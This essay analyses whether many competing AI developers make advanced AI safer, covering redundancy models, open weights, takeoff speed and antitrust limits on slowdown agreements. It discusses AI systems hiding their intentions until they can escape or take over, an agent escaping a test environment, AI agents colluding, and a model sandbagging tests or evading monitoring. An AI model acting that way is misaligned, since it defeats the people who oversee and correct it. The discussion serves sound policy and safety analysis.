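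The table also assumes that nothing would stop a lone developer's disasters, but a government or the developer's own monitoring systems might stop some. If they stopped half, the lone developer's risk would fall to 1%, and twenty developers would have to stop 97.5% of their disasters to match it. Rivalry could also push each developer's risk above 2%, as the race models suggest.

The risk of tyranny favors having more developers. Suppose a lone developer, or the government that controlled it, had a 10% chance of using its position to rule permanently, and that twenty developers had no such chance. The combined risk of disaster or tyranny from one developer would then be 11.8%, which is higher than the risk from five. Twenty developers would be as safe as one if they stopped 69% of their disasters. Anyone who fears abuse of power much more than accidents should therefore want several developers.

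### How much the others could stop

*“Redundant” AI alignment* presents a simple model of n AI systems, each with a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and some chance of turning against people. When one does, the others can shut it down if their combined capability exceeds its own.

If the systems can't combine their efforts at all, only the most capable one can escape, so the danger is the chance that this one goes wrong. Adding systems doesn't reduce that danger, and increases it if more capable systems are more likely to go wrong, because the best of a hundred will usually be more capable than the best of two. If the systems combine perfectly and are fairly evenly matched, the danger shrinks towards zero as their number grows. For cases between these extremes, the model includes a cost of collaboration, c, so that M equal systems together are M^(1−c) times as strong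 as one. When c is 0.5, a hundred systems are ten times as strong as one.

The simulations assume that each system has, on average, a 5% chance of going wrong, and that its pursuers will typically need nearly three times its capability to stop it, since it can hide its intentions until it is ready. With ten systems that are still fairly similar in capability, the chance of catastrophe is 15% or less with 95% confidence, and with 200 it is 1% or less. But if each improvement multiplies a system's capability, the systems' capabilities diverge. In the later simulation, the strongest of ten systems is typically more than a hundred times as capable as the median, compared with four or five times in the earlier one. Even with 200 systems, the risk is then quite likely to exceed 10%. Having many systems therefore helps most early on. The model doesn't account for escaped systems helping one another.

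### Whether one bad system is enough

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more optimistic about having many AIs. They suppose that each new AI has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeated all the others, people would have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survived, about a tenth of them would side with people, and people could gain influence by joining alliances, as small countries do.

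If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned with the public, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. So if one good system can protect everybody, people are much safer with ten systems than with one. But if one bad system can destroy everybody, people survive only if all ten are good, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on the balance of attack and defence, so more developers make the world safer if harm is easier to prevent than to cause, and more dangerous otherwise.

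Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could also die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems. Their example also assumes that whether one system is good is independent of whether the others are. If either every developer knows how to align an AI or none does, all ten systems will be good or all ten will be bad, and having ten instead of one makes no difference.

### Software and disease

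A defender has to close every way into a computer, because an attacker needs only one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may have it when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attack works if the attacker finds one that the defender missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attack succeeds 63% of the time. If that chance rises to 50%, the attack is almost sure to succeed, but at 99.9% it succeeds less than 10% of the time. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for some years before making it much safer.

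Software defenders have an advantage because a patch can reach every computer within hours of being written, but owners still have to install it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled hospitals and factories through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Defenders who learn of a flaw only through an attack also can't fix it until they notice the attack, which can take a while, as OpenAI's July 2026 breach showed.

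Engineered disease looks worse for defenders. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that AI might let people quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compared the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited longer for doses. An unchecked disease whose cases doubled every three days would go from 100 cases to more than 100 million in two months.

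AI systems have already broken into real companies' computers, whereas the fear of AI-made pandemics rests on forecasts and on the knowledge models appear to contain. Amodei himself wants developers to settle whether that fear is justified by testing models before release. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to rely on having many developers to protect against pandemics, because defenders who start after an outbreak will probably be too late, however many there are.

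### Models that anyone can run

The debate over open-weight models is a practical case of this question. In July 2026, after China's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. The signatories argue that outsiders can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

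Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei rejected accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. He called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models.

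People who download a model's released weights don't become leading developers, because training a stronger model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. But a great many people may download the weights, and they can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. If 100,000 people did so, and each had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the total chance of a disaster would be about 10%, the same as for five developers with a 2% chance each.

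Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would wait before restricting open-weight models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he agrees with their defenders that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, a point libertarians should like. He expects governments to react strongly after a small disaster, so he wants campaigners to save their effort for dangers that would give no warning. He includes an AI takeover among these, because a clever system would hide its plans until it could win. He thinks hacking would give warning, since billions of dollars of damage would bring a ban long before the internet collapsed.

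Alexander thinks bioterrorism would probably give warning too. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and the first successes would cause alarm. He admits that attacks may be too rare to provide this warning. If terrorists tried once every five years on average, and AI took one year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of a warning attack in that year would be only 18%. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would raise that chance.

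A ban after the warning would also not remove the copies people already had. Those copies would become less dangerous for hacking each year, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws an old one could exploit. But a model that could design a pandemic virus would stay dangerous until the world had much better protection against disease. Alexander's argument for waiting is therefore good for hacking but weak for biology, where testing a model before releasing its weights would be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

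Alexander also finds it reassuring that closed models are ahead, by about six months in his estimate, because their developers could use that time to warn everyone and prepare. By Raschka's measure, the lead was only about three months by December.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants to shift the balance between attack and defense toward defense. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, responds to Andreessen's enthusiasm for markets and technology by arguing that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead to the technologies that protect people. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposes speeding up defensive technology without handing control to a central authority. He thinks a free society can't last where attack is easy, because it will either suffer a catastrophe or accept a protector who then stays in power for good.

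His main illustration is a pandemic in 2042. Sewer monitors detect most new diseases early, pocket devices test the air, buildings filter it, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halved that number, and 60% of people took precautions that cut their own spread by 60%, each case would lead to an average of 0.96 new ones and the outbreak would shrink. These defenses don't require anyone to know who made the virus or which AI helped.

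Software has something similar in seL4, an operating system core whose security properties engineers have proved mathematically. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* reports that autonomous vehicles and other systems using seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper also suggests requiring America's National Security Agency to disclose the software flaws it has collected, so that companies can fix them.

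Someone has to pay for all this, and a school that filters its air also protects people who contribute nothing towards the cost. Buterin suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Every data centre and biology laboratory would then have a reason to improve its security. Some libertarians would object that this punishes the victim of a break-in.

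The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that defences may not be ready in time. If AI matches people within three years and far surpasses them three years later, few buildings will have new filters by then. If liability proved too weak, he would favour being able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. That is a large concession from a writer who distrusts central control, and it suggests that defence alone can't justify having many developers if progress is fast.

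### Whether many would stay many

Having many developers protects nobody for long if one of them soon defeats the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that wants to disable a rival. Let A be the time that the leader needs to prepare its attack, D the time that the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag. The leader ends up alone if

A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and defence takes 3, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the rival is ready far too late. A rival as far behind as the best open-weight model would be safe only if an attack took more than three months. The lag between the leading closed developers seems shorter, but an attack that took days could still succeed before the rival was ready.

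Buterin's proposal fits this model because people can start preparing defences before the second AI exists. In the example with the 60-day lag, a head start of more than 57 days would save the rival.

The leader might also decide attacking isn't worth the risk. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 50, because nobody would retaliate, that threshold falls to 20%. More rivals make success less likely, since the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90% chance against each, independently, it has a 66% chance of beating four but only a 39% chance of beating nine. If it is unsure whether it is ahead, it has another reason to spend its effort on defence.

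These results favour having many AI systems once dangerous ones exist. However, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that encouraging more developers makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems, or to find and disable one in time. They also assume that AI systems won't make deals with one another. If they did, a leader that gained enough from trade might leave its rivals alone, but a group that agreed to act together could be as hard to resist as a singleton.

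In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the speed of progress makes no difference, because both AIs take the same time to become dangerous and that time cancels out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued otherwise in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a project that takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, after which progress speeds up, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the project reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pattern of progress would matter if relative strength affected the odds of victory, as seems likely. If capability doubled every year, a three-month lead would make a developer 19% stronger than its rival, but if it doubled every month, the same lead would make it eight times as strong.

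Some people want a careful developer to have a large lead. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies can afford costly precautions, such as delaying a risky model, only if they are ahead of their rivals and have some market power. (Mechanize, where Assadi works, sponsored the post.) Alexander has defended a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together at the critical point, make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

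In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that the plan amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race. Every company can believe it is the responsible one. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that if several companies follow the plan, each will see the others' decisions as dangerous and an arms race will result. He would rather spread defensive tools widely. He also suggests splitting a model's weights between several countries so that no single organisation holds them all, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

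In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said he would prefer that everyone pause, and accepted that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree to do so. Decker is right that a company without a lead has little room to wait. But in the public rankings of late 2026, no company has a lead long enough for years of safety work, and trying to create one would push rivals to hurry too.

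### The dispute over sudden takeoff

A single developer could still pull away if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and might outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which firms would copy from and sell to one another, so no project would get far ahead of everyone else combined.

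*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) points to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and after three days of practice it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This is good evidence that AI can pass quickly through the range of human ability, but poor evidence that the first system to do so will remain the only one, because Facebook released a program that could beat professionals about seven months after AlphaGo Zero's developers published their method.

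By 2026 AI was contributing to its own development. Willison reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent, that one of OpenAI's models cut the cost of serving its users by 20%, and that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model built like itself. But coding is only part of research. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research becomes about 1.6 times as fast overall. That limit would disappear if AI could do the rest of the work too, although experiments would still need chips.

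The evidence on speed now favours Yudkowsky more than it did in 2008. Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The evidence on gaps between developers favours Hanson, since the leading companies' published models have remained close in capability and open-weight models have followed within months, even as AI took over more of the research work. But Yudkowsky's prediction concerns systems that can run the whole research process themselves, and a company that had built one might not publish it.

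The gaps also stay small partly because rivals learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The open-weights letter defends this as a normal technique, while Amodei wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. If they did, rivals would probably take longer to catch up. Rivals would have even less to learn from a company that stopped selling its best model and used it only to build the next one.

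## Agreements between developers to slow down

If close competition makes developers rush, they could agree to slow down together. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A slowdown that gives safety researchers more time can also let the leading companies spend less to stay ahead.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. If three sugar refiners agree to produce less, their executives can go to prison. Three AI developers that agreed to hold back better models for a year would also give customers less than competition would, even if they did so because they feared the technology.

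Developers who agree to slow down may break antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. An agreement to delay can also hold back safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

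Officials have been more permissive about sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally exchange warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. Developers can therefore probably share safety tests and research, but agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products is much riskier legally. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue. Even if it promised not to, customers and state attorneys general still could, so full protection would have to come from Congress.

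In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging, and will require government support".

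Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala), so it cannot suspend the Sherman Act. It did not order the companies to slow down either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

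By November, Amodei wanted a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but it would also be the kind of regulation that a voluntary agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

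### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit or a penalty, or name anyone to check compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, describes it as a fancy way of having no limits at all. That is a fair description of the proposal as it stands, although a company might reasonably leave the missing details to negotiation.

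OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praises commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI wants shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, and it reported that the pause had "a real competitive cost". One company can evidently pause for a while without an agreement, but OpenAI does not want to do so alone again.

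Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over N words

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N].

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so developers would promise not to go below the limit. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

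Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples, all OpenAI models, with Anthropic's scores for their overall ability:

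| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A floor on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pretraining also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A floor set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a floor would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly since GPT-5.3.

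Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress such a limit would allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts one can assume that closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a year's progress would take about two years under the limit.

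Kaplan also thinks that developers could make their scores look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler trick might also work. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 is altered so that it gives one word in a thousand a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Its perplexity rises to about 4.28, which could be enough to keep it within a limit, though it may be just as useful as before. Auditors who could read the training code would have a good chance of noticing the change.

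His remaining objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a model that recognises a test can do badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues would accept the perplexity limit anyway if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could amend a flawed standard later.

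### Three developers and an outsider

Suppose three developers agree to go slowly for a year, and that the market they compete for is worth $90 billion. If all keep the agreement, they split the market equally and face a 2% chance of a disaster that wipes out everyone's profits. A lone cheat gets $54 billion and leaves $18 billion to each of the others, and the chance of disaster rises to 10%. Two cheats get $40 billion each and leave $10 billion, with a 15% chance. If all three cheat, they split the market equally again, but the chance is 20%. Each developer's expected profit is then:

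| Other members who cheat | If it keeps the agreement | If it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29.4 billion | $48.6 billion |
| One | $16.2 billion | $34 billion |
| Both | $8.5 billion | $24 billion |

Each developer does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do, so a promise without enforcement fails. All three end up with $24 billion when they could have had $29.4 billion.

Libertarian principles allow developers to enforce an agreement to slow down without a regulator. Even Rothbard, who thought courts should not enforce mere promises, would let people agree to forfeit money if they broke one. Each developer could leave a deposit with a bank and lose it if evaluators caught it cheating. A developer can gain at most $19.2 billion by cheating. If evaluators catch 80% of cheaters, a deposit of just over $24 billion is enough to deter cheating, but if they catch half, the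 deposit has to exceed $38.4 billion. Few AI companies have that much cash to spare, though they could pledge shares instead. The forfeited money should go to a charity, because other developers in the agreement would have a reason to make false accusations if they stood to receive it.

The temptation to break the agreement also grows with time. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a slowdown, even if nobody used them in a large training run. A company that broke the agreement after a year could use them all at once. If that raised its gain to $30 billion, the deposit would have to rise to $37.5 billion, assuming the same rate of detection.

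Now add a fourth developer that never signed. It is three months behind, like the best open-weight model in December 2026, and it continues at full speed. If the members halve their pace, the outsider draws level in six months. If they stop completely, it takes three. Suppose they will tolerate the slowdown only until their lead has shrunk to one month. With a lead of L months, a minimum lead of m, and a pace that is a fraction s of full speed, the slowdown lasts

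(L − m) / (1 − s) months.

A voluntary agreement to slow down can delay the most advanced systems only by as much of the members' lead over an outside developer as they are willing to give up. If they will give up two months, they can work at half speed for four months or stop for two, and either way they end up two months behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay would be longer if the outsider depended on copying the members' products, since it would slow down with them.

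The members could pay the outsider to join. Together they gain $16.2 billion by not racing, so they could afford a large payment, but paying one outsider would encourage others to become a threat and ask for money too. The members could also persuade chipmakers not to supply the outsider. Libertarians generally accept boycotts, but the chipmakers would lose sales, and under present law a joint boycott might itself be an antitrust offence.

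The last option is to force the outsider to comply, which is regulation. Because the outsider never agreed to the contract, a libertarian would have to justify this by arguing that the outsider's training run endangers other people, as in Nozick's case of the dangerous factory. But if that is true, the members' training runs may endanger people too, and the government would have grounds to restrain them with or without an agreement. A domestic law also won't reach an outsider abroad, which is why Amodei's plan ends with diplomacy.

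A strict libertarian can fairly complain that the state is part of the problem, because antitrust law can block agreements to slow down. Many libertarians would repeal antitrust law, since they see a cartel as a contract between willing parties. On that view, an exemption for safety agreements is deregulation, and companies that want to slow down shouldn't need anyone's permission. Judging by the numbers above, permission would probably help less than they might hope, at least while capable developers remain outside the agreement.

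### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics on the left and right suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but supports safety talks and suggests how to structure them. The suspicion is reasonable because an agreement on pace needs much of what a price cartel needs. Stigler explained in 1964 that cartels depend on their members' ability to detect secret price cuts. Published loss figures and resident evaluators would help developers detect a member moving faster than agreed, but regular meetings would also give rivals an opportunity to discuss prices.

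The conservative commentator Ann Coulter objects to both regulation and exemptions. *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (Coulter, 2026) presents alarm about AI as an attempt by AI's billionaire owners to crush competitors, and cites Stigler on regulatory capture. Coulter writes that established airlines warned from 1938 to 1978 that competition would make planes crash, but that fatal crashes became much rarer after Congress deregulated the industry. She also mentions that Philip Morris lobbied for a tobacco law that restricted the kinds of advertising a new brand would need.

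The tobacco example is a good one, but the airline example supports a different conclusion from hers. Congress kept federal safety rules when it deregulated the airlines, so American flying became cheaper and safer under both competition and strict safety regulation. The history shows that an industry's warnings about competition can be self-serving, but not that safety rules were unnecessary.

Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit on how capable models can be would stop anyone from overtaking the leaders and save them the cost of the next model. But it would also let weaker companies catch up, which a monopolist would not want. Whether incumbents gain depends largely on whether the terms spare smaller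 developers, as SB 53 does.

Developers could reduce the danger of a cartel by limiting their agreement to training and release, and continuing to compete on price, reliability and honesty. If prices rose well above costs while the agreement was in force, antitrust officials would have a reason to investigate, though shortages of computing power could also raise prices.

Amodei thinks that competition can make companies more careful without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" should appeal to libertarians. It probably works well for practices that cost little compared with a good researcher, such as publishing a risk report. But Amodei has also asked for legislation, so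 he evidently doesn't think it is enough to slow the whole industry.

### Using the state to increase competition

Some supporters of competition want the government to create more of it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor with ties to the Cato Institute, worries that a few companies will dominate AI because data, chips and talent cost so much. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) proposes that governments open their data to developers, build public computing centres and support joint research on basic problems such as alignment. The research would follow the example of Sematech, a consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987 with government money. He also welcomes the disclosures that SB 53 requires, because buyers need information to choose a safer model.

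Frazier cites the historical example of Western Union, which came to dominate the American telegraph. In the 1880s it charged 38 cents for ten words, while a customer in England could send twenty for 25 cents. He attributes the lower price to Europe's more competitive market, but the British Post Office had taken over the country's telegraph companies in 1870 and held a legal monopoly. The comparison shows that a private monopoly can serve customers badly, but it is not evidence that competition lowered the price.

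He concedes that more laboratories at the frontier may make loss of control or the theft of model weights more likely. He accepts that risk because he regards stagnation under a few companies as certain and the worst disasters as only possible. That reasoning works for harms of similar size, but it is much less convincing when one of them is human extinction.

Another approach is to use antitrust law to keep existing AI systems apart. Officials can already block mergers that would substantially reduce competition. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. A broader rule could forbid rival companies from letting one AI system make decisions for all of them or giving their agents a shared memory. This would help preserve the separation that Drexler thinks makes collusion harder. It wouldn't cover agents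 that keep prices high without communicating, as those in the pricing experiments did.

Such a rule could also block useful cooperation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. People who fear a race would want a company to keep that promise, but people who fear a singleton might want antitrust officials to stop the company from doing so.

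Someone who values competition because it makes AI safer doesn't have to support all of this. They may think the market already supplies enough rivals, which the close rankings of late 2026 make plausible. They may also expect officials to favour obedient companies, and a laboratory that depends on public computing centres would be a poor check on the government that owns them. But they can't object merely that a market without intervention would have produced fewer companies. If safety requires several independent developers and economies of scale leave only one, they have to accept some intervention or give up the protection of competition.

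The safety argument for competition does not always favour having more developers of the most powerful models. Subsidising new developers could make a race worse. Spending the same money on independent evaluators, or on computing power for researchers who look for faults in existing models, would add people who can expose developers' mistakes without adding another developer. A strict libertarian would still object to funding this through taxes.
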